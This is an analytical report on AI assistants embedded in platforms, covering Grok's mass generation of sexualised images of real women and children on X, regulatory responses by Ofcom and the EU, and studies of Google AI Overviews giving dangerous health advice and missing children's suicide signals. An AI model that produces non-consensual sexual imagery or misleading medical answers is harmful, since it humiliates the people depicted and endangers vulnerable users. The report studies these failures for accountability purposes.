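This research on real conversations was possible only because Grok replies in public. The news site Indicator runs a public dashboard, described in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, that tracks which posts attract the most fact-checking requests and how Grok typically answers. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) uses public requests to study sexualised images. Because xAI publishes system prompts, researchers can also compare Grok's replies before and after a known change to the prompts.

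Researchers still have to obtain the posts. Wack and Warren used an export from a commercial service, and DFRLab used a paid monitoring tool. Bobek and colleagues had to search X's data minute by minute because X capped the number of results. Researchers often can't share the text, either. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok but released only identification numbers and annotations, so anyone repeating the work must retrieve whichever posts are still online.

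Deleted posts are the biggest gap in the data. Migliarini and colleagues collected posts from March to early October 2025, a period that includes the July incident, but their software flagged only 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic and none as attacks on people's identity. The software may have missed some, but xAI had also removed many of the worst posts, and the researchers treat their figure as a minimum. A company that deletes more of its failures will look safer in any record compiled from surviving posts.

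There are good reasons to let users erase what they wrote, and xAI was right to take down posts that accused a stranger of celebrating children's deaths. But it could keep copies of Grok's deleted replies, remove the names and give researchers access. A deleted reply no longer counts as public data, so researchers in the EU would have to request it through a national regulator under the Digital Services Act, and the request could succeed only if the company had kept the text.

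## Grok's image editing on X

From late December 2025, X users could ask Grok to alter a photograph in a thread as easily as they could ask it to check a fact. Within days, many were using it to alter photographs of women, and some children, to show them in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

### A photograph, an editor and an audience

The harm arose because people had already posted pictures of themselves on X, users could request an edit by replying to a post, and Grok published the altered picture in the same thread. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) notes that users needed only ordinary photos posted online.

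Nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude, existed before Grok could make such images. Someone using a separate website has to save the photograph, find a tool, upload the picture and post the result. If half the people tempted to do this gave up at each step, one in sixteen would finish. On X, users only had to write a reply. Removing these steps matters little to a determined abuser, but a good deal to someone acting on a whim or joining in because others are.

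Posting the edited image in the thread increased the harm to the person pictured, because an altered image under a woman's selfie reaches people who follow her, possibly including colleagues and relatives. The Guardian reported on roughly 500 posts collected by a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Some were replies to women's selfies, and users coached one another on how to word their requests.

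Because the images were published, victims could at least find out about them and object. On 5 January one woman responded to a sexualised picture of herself with "Immediately delete this". *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), quotes her post. It also quotes Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, who said that earlier nudification tools were harder to use, reached fewer people and weren't part of a big social network.

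In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argues that the problem of sexualized images on X goes much further than Grok, and says that X blocked the group's research into it.

### From the launch to the block

The Center for Countering Digital Hate dates the start of the surge to 29 December, shortly after Elon Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

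The Center counted 4.6 million images over a period that began two days earlier. If the two counts are comparable, Grok posted about 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, up from some 16,000 a day the week before. The daily average then rose to nearly 500,000. The button alone may have increased use several times over before Musk's picture drew more attention to it, although a small mismatch between the counts would greatly change the estimate for those two days.

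On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that engagement had just reached the highest level in the company's history. He didn't mention the images. X restricted Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 January, according to the Times, or 9 January, according to the Center. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still make them.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, so the block seems to have depended partly on the garment.

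Several countries temporarily banned Grok, as AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores despite an open letter from 28 women's and other advocacy groups, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

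### An estimate of three million

The best-known figure for the scale of the episode comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). It estimates that Grok made 3,002,712 sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or about 190 a minute. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and the Center applied that share to the total.

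An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed any of the following:

- a person in a sexual position, angle or situation
- a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing
- sexual fluids

Chance in drawing the sample adds little uncertainty, only about 30,000 images either way. Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more. The Center gives the tool an F1 score of 95%. The score combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with recall (*R*), the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged:

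F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the tool wrongly flagged about as many images as it missed, the errors would cancel out. At worst, if all the errors went in one direction, a score of 95% would mean the true total was as low as about 2.7 million or as high as about 3.3 million. This assumes that the tool did as well on the whole sample as in testing.

The definition of a sexualised image affects the total far more than these errors do. Swimwear is enough for an image to count, so a holiday picture could qualify. The researchers also did not analyse the users' requests or the original photographs, so their estimate of three million sexualised images is not a count of victims. They could not tell how many images altered a picture of a real person, how many people had consented, or how many originals were already sexualised.

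Two other analyses help check it. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through one model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then reviewed a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images, mostly from before the peak.

| | Images analysed | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
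| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The Times put its total at 1.8 million and called that conservative. Its count left out men and children, which explains part of the gap between its total and the Center's. The two totals are close enough to ease concerns about relying on the Center, which campaigns against online abuse and which Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

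For comparison, a large forum for sexual deepfakes of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The numbers measure different things, since many of Grok's images showed swimwear, but they still suggest how much more a popular platform can produce in nine days than a specialised site can gather in years.

### What the figure of 23,000 counts

The Center also estimated that Grok made 23,338 sexualised images of children. It found 101 in its sample, using an AI-assisted search followed by a manual check that the person was clearly under 18, and scaled up from there, with each sampled image representing about 231 in the full set. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

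The 23,338 images are photorealistic and show people who are clearly children and who meet the definition above, for which swimwear alone is enough. Some may legally be child sexual abuse material, but the Center did not classify them that way, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing such material. It is not known how many show real children. Engadget describes one that was made from a selfie a child had taken before school.

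Later writers have often left out these limits. The Daily Aus reported in *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* that the Center had found child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds. Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 such images, although that figure is not a minimum or a legal finding.

The Internet Watch Foundation classifies this material for British law enforcement. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that by 8 January the foundation had found clearly illegal images of girls on the dark web that someone had allegedly made with Grok, but nothing in that category from the Grok chatbot on X. This was one organisation's view while images were still appearing in large numbers, so it can't rule out illegal images on X.

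The images are harmful even on a narrower reading of the number. A girl whose classmates see a sexualised picture of her is hurt whether or not it meets a criminal definition. X was also slow to remove images it could have found. On 15 January, the day after the block, 29 of the 101 were still in public posts. If the sample was typical, several thousand were still up. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct web address could often still view it.

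### What Grok still made after the block

The January limits applied to Grok's account on X but not to its separate app and website. The two versions then behaved differently, which gives some idea of the effect of placing Grok on X.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Much of the fall therefore came before or just as X announced its full block. X may have tightened its filters earlier, or free users may have been making most of the sexualised requests. AI Forensics found that people could still use Grok's own site and app to make far more explicit images than on X, including images of full nudity and sexual acts.

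For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok a series of requests after the new limits. It sometimes produced sexualised images even when they said that the person pictured had not consented. But Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same large numbers, according to the Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

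The worst images thus came from the standalone service, while the huge volume of public images came from the built-in one. This fits the idea that a model and its filters determine how bad an image can get, while placement determines how many people make one and who sees it. But the comparison has a major gap, because nobody outside the company can count privately made images. If someone alters a teenager's picture in the app and passes it around a school, none of these estimates include it. In one lawsuit, three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers used Grok to make illegal images from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs.

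In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X continues to host CSAM content*.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove such content swiftly once it becomes aware of it. Priority illegal content includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

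In February and March, Ofcom audited X and Grok using accounts and devices that its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom does not appear to have published the results.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator's page on the case, says that accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check, but only under specific conditions. Ofcom added that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. X fixed it immediately.

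Ofcom has published no finding on consent. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) mentions such a finding in its coverage of Ofcom's October update, but this appears to be the February result from Reuters reporters.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content, including how X handles reports and complaints about it. It set aside X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful content, without deciding whether the company had met them. Ofcom is still gathering evidence and considering whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law. If it does, it will issue a provisional decision, and X can respond before the final one. Ofcom had issued neither decision by early December.

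Narrowing the case is sensible if it brings a decision sooner, because Ofcom opened it over illegal images. Still, X blocked the tool about two weeks after launching it, while Ofcom has spent almost eleven months without reaching a provisional view. Ofcom says such investigations typically take months. Any ruling will come too late to help women whose pictures are already circulating, so its main value will be in influencing what other platforms do before they release similar tools.

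### The gap in the Online Safety Act

Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service for making the same illegal image. Ofcom (2026) explained in an update on 3 February that the Act excludes some chatbots and, for those it covers, imposes duties on only some of their output.

| What the chatbot does | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Talks to one user, doesn't search the web and can't make pornography | Nothing |
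| Makes a pornographic image in a private chat | Age checks to keep children out |
| Makes other images in a private chat without searching the web | Generally nothing |
| Makes an image that users share with one another on the service | Duties on illegal content and on protecting children |

The Act therefore let Ofcom ask whether the Grok app kept children away from pornography, but not whether xAI had done enough to stop the app from making illegal pictures of children. A user who makes or keeps such a picture commits a crime. Since 6 February it has also been a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. These offences apply to individual users and do not let Ofcom examine how easy xAI made it to create the images.

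Ofcom can regulate a chatbot more easily when it is inside a social network, because the network is built for sharing. Publishing Grok's images in threads made the harm worse, but it also made the chatbot's output subject to the law. X has the same duties for an image that Grok posts in a thread as for a picture that a person uploads. If someone makes the image in the standalone app and then posts it on X, the duties fall on X, and the maker of the tool has none.

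One argument for treating publication more strictly than private use is that a picture nobody else sees doesn't humiliate its subject. The argument is weak for pictures that are illegal even to make, and a private picture can quickly become public. The government's plan to put all chatbots under duties on illegal content would deal with this gap. Meanwhile, the Information Commissioner's Office, which investigated My AI, has opened its own inquiry into X and xAI. Data-protection law covers how companies use people's photographs, so the inquiry doesn't depend on whether anyone shared the edited pictures.

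### The risk assessments that left out Grok

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings over X's assessment of Grok's risks. Such proceedings move enforcement for the possible breaches from national regulators to the Commission, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act's transparency rules. As of 3 December 2026, it had not decided the Grok case.

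Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, and she argues that they should have. Grok comes in three variants, and based on the corporate and technical links between Grok and X, she concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. A platform has to assess both. She argues that the yearly assessment would lose much of its value if a platform could leave out an integrated service at will.

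The argument is persuasive for Grok on X, where it has an account, draws on users' posts and publishes its output in threads. It is harder to make for someone who uses Grok's own website without using X. The omission matters less in the first assessments under the Act, which were due in the summer of 2023, before xAI had released Grok. By the summer of 2025, Grok had been replying in public threads for months and had praised Hitler in some of them, so its absence from a list of X's risks is difficult to defend.

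Yearly reports from before December 2025 could not have covered the one-click editor in its final form. But the Act also requires a platform to assess its risks before releasing a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. An editor that lets strangers alter any photograph on a social network seems a clear example. If X did not assess the editor before releasing it, the Commission would have a more direct complaint than a gap in an annual report.

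Vergnolle also criticises the reports for treating the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to X. A child without an account can still appear in a sexualised image, for example after a parent posts a family picture, and no age check would protect that child. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a "low risk item", on the grounds that X's controls were managing it.

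### X's account of what happened

X does not appear to have answered Vergnolle's argument. Its public position mostly concerns who was to blame for the images. In January the company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It gave a fuller account in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The states allege that Musk's companies misled consumers about safety and deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users.

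*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes X's reply. The company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that people who tried to make it had broken the rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly to tighten Grok's protections, and that users who attempt such crimes should face prosecution. xAI had already sued one user in July. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk has also denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images". The article covers a lawsuit by a woman who says Grok turned pictures of her into new illegal ones.

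Users share the blame, since each image began with a user's request. X's account of circumvention may well be right about some of the explicit images of children, because people who want those have strong reasons to look for ways around a filter, but it doesn't explain the millions of other pictures. Users openly asked for swimwear edits, and Grok made them until X changed the rule. The company's owner had also helped popularise the feature with a bikini picture of his own, so it is hard to call those requests circumvention.

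The call for prosecutions would also be more convincing if xAI sent better tips to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such tips. Harrison Dupré writes that, according to the center, more than 90% of xAI's tips were useless because they lacked key information.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban is an addition to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes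 effect* (2026).

*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be explicit, informed and freely given. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Unlike Britain's Online Safety Act, the EU ban doesn't depend on whether anyone shares the image, so it should cover the standalone Grok app as well as Grok on X. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta, which distribute other companies' tools, how they keep nudification apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

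Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act. The new rule covers what an AI system can make, while the Digital Services Act covers what a platform spreads, but her doubt about enforcement looks reasonable so far. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, though small anonymous sites will probably be harder to pursue than a company such as X.

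The ban may also miss much of what happened in January. Many of the estimated three million images might have been legal under it, because a picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't obviously show her "intimate parts". The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

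## AI answers in search results

Google's AI Overviews appear above the links after an ordinary search, without the user asking for an AI answer. On X, somebody has to tag Grok before it replies, and in Meta's apps a user can accidentally turn a search into a chat with an AI.

### How Google makes a summary

Google's Gemini models write each overview from pages in the company's search index, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining AI Overviews*. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Usually, the system finds pages relevant to the question and gives the model both the question and the text of those pages. The model writes an answer, and the system links statements in the answer to the pages that are supposed to support them.

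Retrieval gives the model information newer than its training data and gives readers sources to check. It doesn't guarantee a true answer, because the model can misrepresent a source or repeat errors in the source.

Google shows an AI Overview when its systems judge that generative AI can be "especially helpful", according to its page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Most health questions seem to qualify. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports overviews for 84% of 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, most of them from real Bing searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports them for 96.4% of 3,611 health questions searched in September 2026. The two sets of questions differ too much to show whether overviews have become more common.

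Google makes part of its decision about whether to show an AI overview after the model has written it. In the code of the results pages, Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that Google had hidden, about one in nine of those it had generated. The hidden overviews missed the point of the question more often than the visible ones, and many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Google can therefore already stop some bad answers after they are written and show the results page without an overview.

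### AI Overviews, AI Mode and the missing off switch

AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, has its own tab beside "News" and "Images". People can open it deliberately, but they also enter it by asking a follow-up question under an overview, and the context of the first search carries over.

| | AI Overviews | AI Mode | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people reach it | It appears above the results | They open a tab or ask a follow-up question | They open the app |
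| Holds a conversation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parents and schools can turn it off but keep Search | No | No | Yes |

Adults can't turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode for themselves either. When Google launched overviews in May 2024, it offered a "Web" filter that shows only links (9to5Google, 2024). But users can select the filter only after searching, when the overview has already appeared, according to *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026). *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) describes two workarounds that avoid much of the AI, but not all. In June 2026 Google announced a setting that lets website owners keep their pages out of its AI answers, according to *Google Gives Publishers New Controls Over AI Overviews and AI Search Results* (ChatAI, 2026).

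In November 2026, Google announced that it would turn off AI tools for school pupils by default from early 2027 and let administrators turn them back on. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that schools banning AI will also lose Search, because it includes AI features that nobody can disable. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its monopoly to force AI on schools. He had already paused generative AI in the city's public schools through eighth grade.

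Google called the change "more choice, not less" and promised that AI answers in schools would guide pupils through problems step by step, according to *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026). Such guidance would address a real problem, since AI Mode had completed all 180 school assignments that testers gave it earlier in the year. But it doesn't help a teacher who wants pupils to practise choosing between sources.

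TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’* takes its headline from Google's reason for refusing to separate search from AI. This is hard to accept as a technical claim, because Google's Web filter already produces a page of links without an AI overview. Google may have commercial reasons for not making that page the default in schools, but if so, it should defend them.

### What people do when a summary appears

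The best evidence on how people respond to summaries comes from 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, record their browsing. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder gives the results for the nearly 69,000 searches in the study:

| | With a summary | Without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
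| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than others. Someone asking how long to boil an egg has less reason to click a result than someone searching for their bank by name. A search that ends without a click can also be a success if the user found the answer on the results page. As with Meta AI, only a randomised test could isolate the effect of the summaries.

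The 1% figure matters more for safety. If it also holds for misleading overviews, about one in a hundred people who see one will open a page it cites. Google advises users to check important information in more than one place, but very few seem to use the overview's links to do so.

Pew's sample included no children. A 2026 Common Sense Media survey found that three-quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 use AI summaries in search results, according to Grabenstein.

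### Early errors and false health advice

Soon after the launch in 2024, users shared overviews that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The glue came from an old joke on Reddit and the rocks from a satirical article, so the system had found real pages but presented their jokes as real advice. These mistakes embarrassed Google but were easy to spot.

Mistakes about illness are harder to notice. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) described an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". These patients often struggle to keep their weight up, so cutting out fat can leave them short of calories. Another overview listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The answer changed when the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, repeated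 the search, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026).

Google replied that the vast majority of overviews were factual and that many of the newspaper's examples were "incomplete screenshots". It still removed some health summaries within days. Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that one overview had given false information about liver function tests that could mislead people with serious liver disease.

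The Guardian chose its examples by hand, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but the removals suggest that Google found fault with at least some of them. Removing individual summaries is a limited remedy because people can word the same question in many ways and the model writes a new answer each time.

The newspaper also challenged Google's statement that overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory accused the company of playing down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong. Hu and colleagues had found in 2025 that only 11% of overviews about pregnancy and baby care suggested consulting a health professional. They acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need that suggestion; a parent asking when babies start to smile, for example, may not need a doctor.

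### An audit against physicians' marking schemes

Agnoli and colleagues ran the largest recent test of health answers. They took their questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI models. For each question, physicians wrote a marking scheme that awards points for what a good answer should include and deducts them for particular errors. The schemes contained more than 41,000 criteria, too many to mark by hand, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade the answers. In a sample of 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

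| Measure | Overviews with this measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Points for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Made an error the physicians had specifically warned against | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Contained no factual errors, on a general check | 861 | 93.4% |
| Referred emergencies with appropriate urgency | 413 | 94.9% |

The overviews score low on completeness partly because they average 283 words, while the physicians wrote their scoring schemes for somewhat longer answers. Omissions also account for 89% of the accuracy points lost.

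Length doesn't excuse the specific errors. One marking scheme counted it as an error to recommend blood tests every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Where physicians had anticipated such an error, more than a fifth of the overviews made at least one. The general check gave a much better result, 93.4%, but 28% of the overviews that passed it contained one of the specific errors. GPT-4.1 apparently missed mistakes in the general check that it found when the scheme described what to look for. Anyone quoting a single accuracy rate for AI answers should therefore explain how the marker looked for mistakes.

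The result for emergencies is good for an automatic summary, but on the remaining 5%, about 21 questions, someone might have waited too long.

HealthBench questions are longer than most searches. When the researchers repeated the analysis with questions of 44 words or fewer, their main conclusions held. All the results come from three days in September 2026, and Google changes the feature often.

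### Links that don't support the answer

Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the linked pages supported the overviews. They used a classifier that compares a statement with a source, and corrected for its tendency to be stricter than human readers. They estimated that 57% of the statements they could check had support on a cited page, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims without any link. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

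Other researchers have found that overviews are better supported on simpler questions. An evaluation by Oumi, the developer of the classifier, put the supported share at 67%, and an academic study of non-medical searches found 11% of claims unsupported. These studies used different questions, and the second used a different model to judge the claims, so the difference in results doesn't measure how much worse overviews are on health.

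The links were also a poor guide to medical accuracy. Overviews that matched their sources scored no better on the physicians' schemes than those that didn't, and overviews without links scored about as well as those with them. The model may rely mostly on its training, or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, but the researchers couldn't tell which. People tend to trust an AI answer more when it has links, so the links may lead them to trust these overviews more than they should.

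### Whether ordinary search results are better

Bad medical advice was common on the web long before Google began summarising pages, and someone who skips an AI overview may click on a page with worse advice. Google made a similar argument when it told the Guardian that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a passage from a single page.

Hu and colleagues compared overviews and snippets on 322 results pages that contained both. The two contradicted each other on about a third of the pages, most often over a number, such as the age at which a baby can do something. For people who read only the highlighted text, the share would be 41%. In each case at least one answer was wrong or incomplete, but the researchers didn't determine which. Snippets included medical warnings even less often (7%) than overviews did, and linked to more commercial sites.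 Even if Google is right that overviews and snippets are equally accurate, that isn't very reassuring.

Comparisons of the overviews' sources with the ordinary links have given mixed results. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, the overviews cited fewer than half of the pages in Google's own top five. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government health services. Their sources scored lower on four of six measures of credibility, such as whether a page identifies a qualified author, but the differences were small. The study of non-medical searches, however, found that overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of results.

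These studies compare sources, which is only part of the question. Agnoli and colleagues didn't mark the top five pages against the physicians' marking schemes, so their audit can't show whether a person would learn more from the links. People who read several pages can notice when the pages disagree, but many people never read that far. In Pew's data, 85% of searches without a summary ended without a click on an ordinary result, so without an overview, people often just glance at a few headlines.

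An error in an AI overview is more serious than the same error further down the results page. Google spent decades developing its rankings, with stricter standards for health, so people have reason to expect the best information at the top. The overview appears above every result and reads like Google's own answer, whereas readers can compare a mistaken page in fourth place with the three above it.

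### Searches by children in distress

A chatbot can ask what a person means when a message is vague or worrying. An overview gives one answer, and the user has to move to AI Mode to say more. In the HealthBench audit, the questions overviews handled worst included some that were too incomplete to answer well without asking for more detail.

For Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), testers had more than 2,600 interactions with the two features, using accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. AI Overviews missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide and half of the indirect ones, according to Grabenstein. When a tester wrote that they wouldn't need their Gmail account "after im gone" and asked how their mother could get into it, the overview explained how to set up access for her. That answer would help an adult putting their affairs in order, but it should have directed a child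 to a crisis line.

AI Mode did somewhat better. It gave a helpline or medical referral in response to 77% of messages about substance abuse, compared with 63% for overviews. It also identified a graze on the hand as a possible sign of an eating disorder, while the overview treated it as a skin problem. But when a 15-year-old's account reported drinking every day, AI Mode gave hangover tips. Neither feature distinguished an 11-year-old from a 17-year-old.

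Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI assessments, said that other Gemini products more consistently directed children at risk of self-harm to help than overviews did, so Google already had the technology to do better. He suggested that Google might use a cheaper and faster model for overviews because so many people see them, which would explain their weaker protection, but he said he didn't know.

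Google called the test queries "ambiguous and contrived" and said it couldn't reproduce many of the answers. People do mostly type questions or keywords into a search box, and few would mention that they drink every day. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* also notes that the test didn't measure how often children encounter harmful answers. Google's failure to reproduce answers is weaker evidence against the test, because their wording changes from one search to the next. Google has itself encouraged people to write conversationally by putting a box for follow-up questions under the overview.

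Parents can block Search altogether through Family Link, Google's parental-control service, or turn off the standalone Gemini app. They can't remove the AI answers from Search and keep the links.

### Reddit Answers in a medical forum

Social platforms have also added AI answers to their own search. In October 2025 a moderator of Reddit's family medicine forum noticed that Reddit Answers, which builds its replies from posts on the site, was responding automatically to people who posted there. The moderator warned members not to trust it and said it was spreading "grossly dangerous misinformation".

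A healthcare worker tested the feature by posting in the forum, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'*. A link to information about treating chronic pain appeared under the post. The first source cited there urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects that is illegal in some US states. This was a single test, but stopping prescribed medicine suddenly can be dangerous.

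Reddit depends on volunteer moderators to set and enforce each forum's rules. If a member had recommended high-dose kratom in the family medicine forum, the moderators could have deleted the post, but they could not switch off Reddit Answers. The AI could therefore display, under a post in a forum where readers expect to hear from doctors, advice that the moderators would have removed. Other users could reply in the original discussion that the advice was dangerous, but someone who saw only the AI's answer might never see those replies.

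## Whether built-in assistants are riskier than standalone chatbots

The built-in assistants from Snap, Meta, X and Google have all given people harmful answers, but so have standalone chatbots. The best-known lawsuits over suicides concern the standalone services ChatGPT and Character.AI. Anyone who claims that building an assistant into a platform makes it more dangerous has to show risks beyond those every chatbot carries.

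### Which chatbots teenagers use

Meta AI is far behind ChatGPT among American teenagers, even though about six in ten or more of them use Instagram, where it is built in. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 from September and October 2025. The survey found that 59% used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Microsoft's Copilot, 9% Character.AI and 3% Anthropic's Claude. About three times as many teenagers therefore used ChatGPT, which they had to look for, as used Meta AI, which Meta put in their inboxes.

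The survey also suggests that placement may affect which assistant teenagers use. Teenagers in poorer households use Facebook more and ChatGPT less than those in richer ones, and they are somewhat more likely to use Meta AI.

| Household income | Facebook | Meta AI | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 46% | 23% | 19% | 48% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 39% | 25% | 25% | 53% |
| $75,000 or more | 27% | 18% | 23% | 62% |

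Gemini, which isn't part of Facebook, doesn't follow the same pattern. But the differences for Meta AI are only a few percentage points, and the figures by race give reason not to read much into them. Black teenagers are about twice as likely as white teenagers to use Meta AI (32% against 15%), and they are also more likely to be on Instagram. But the racial gap in Gemini use is almost as wide, so Instagram can't fully explain the gap for Meta AI.

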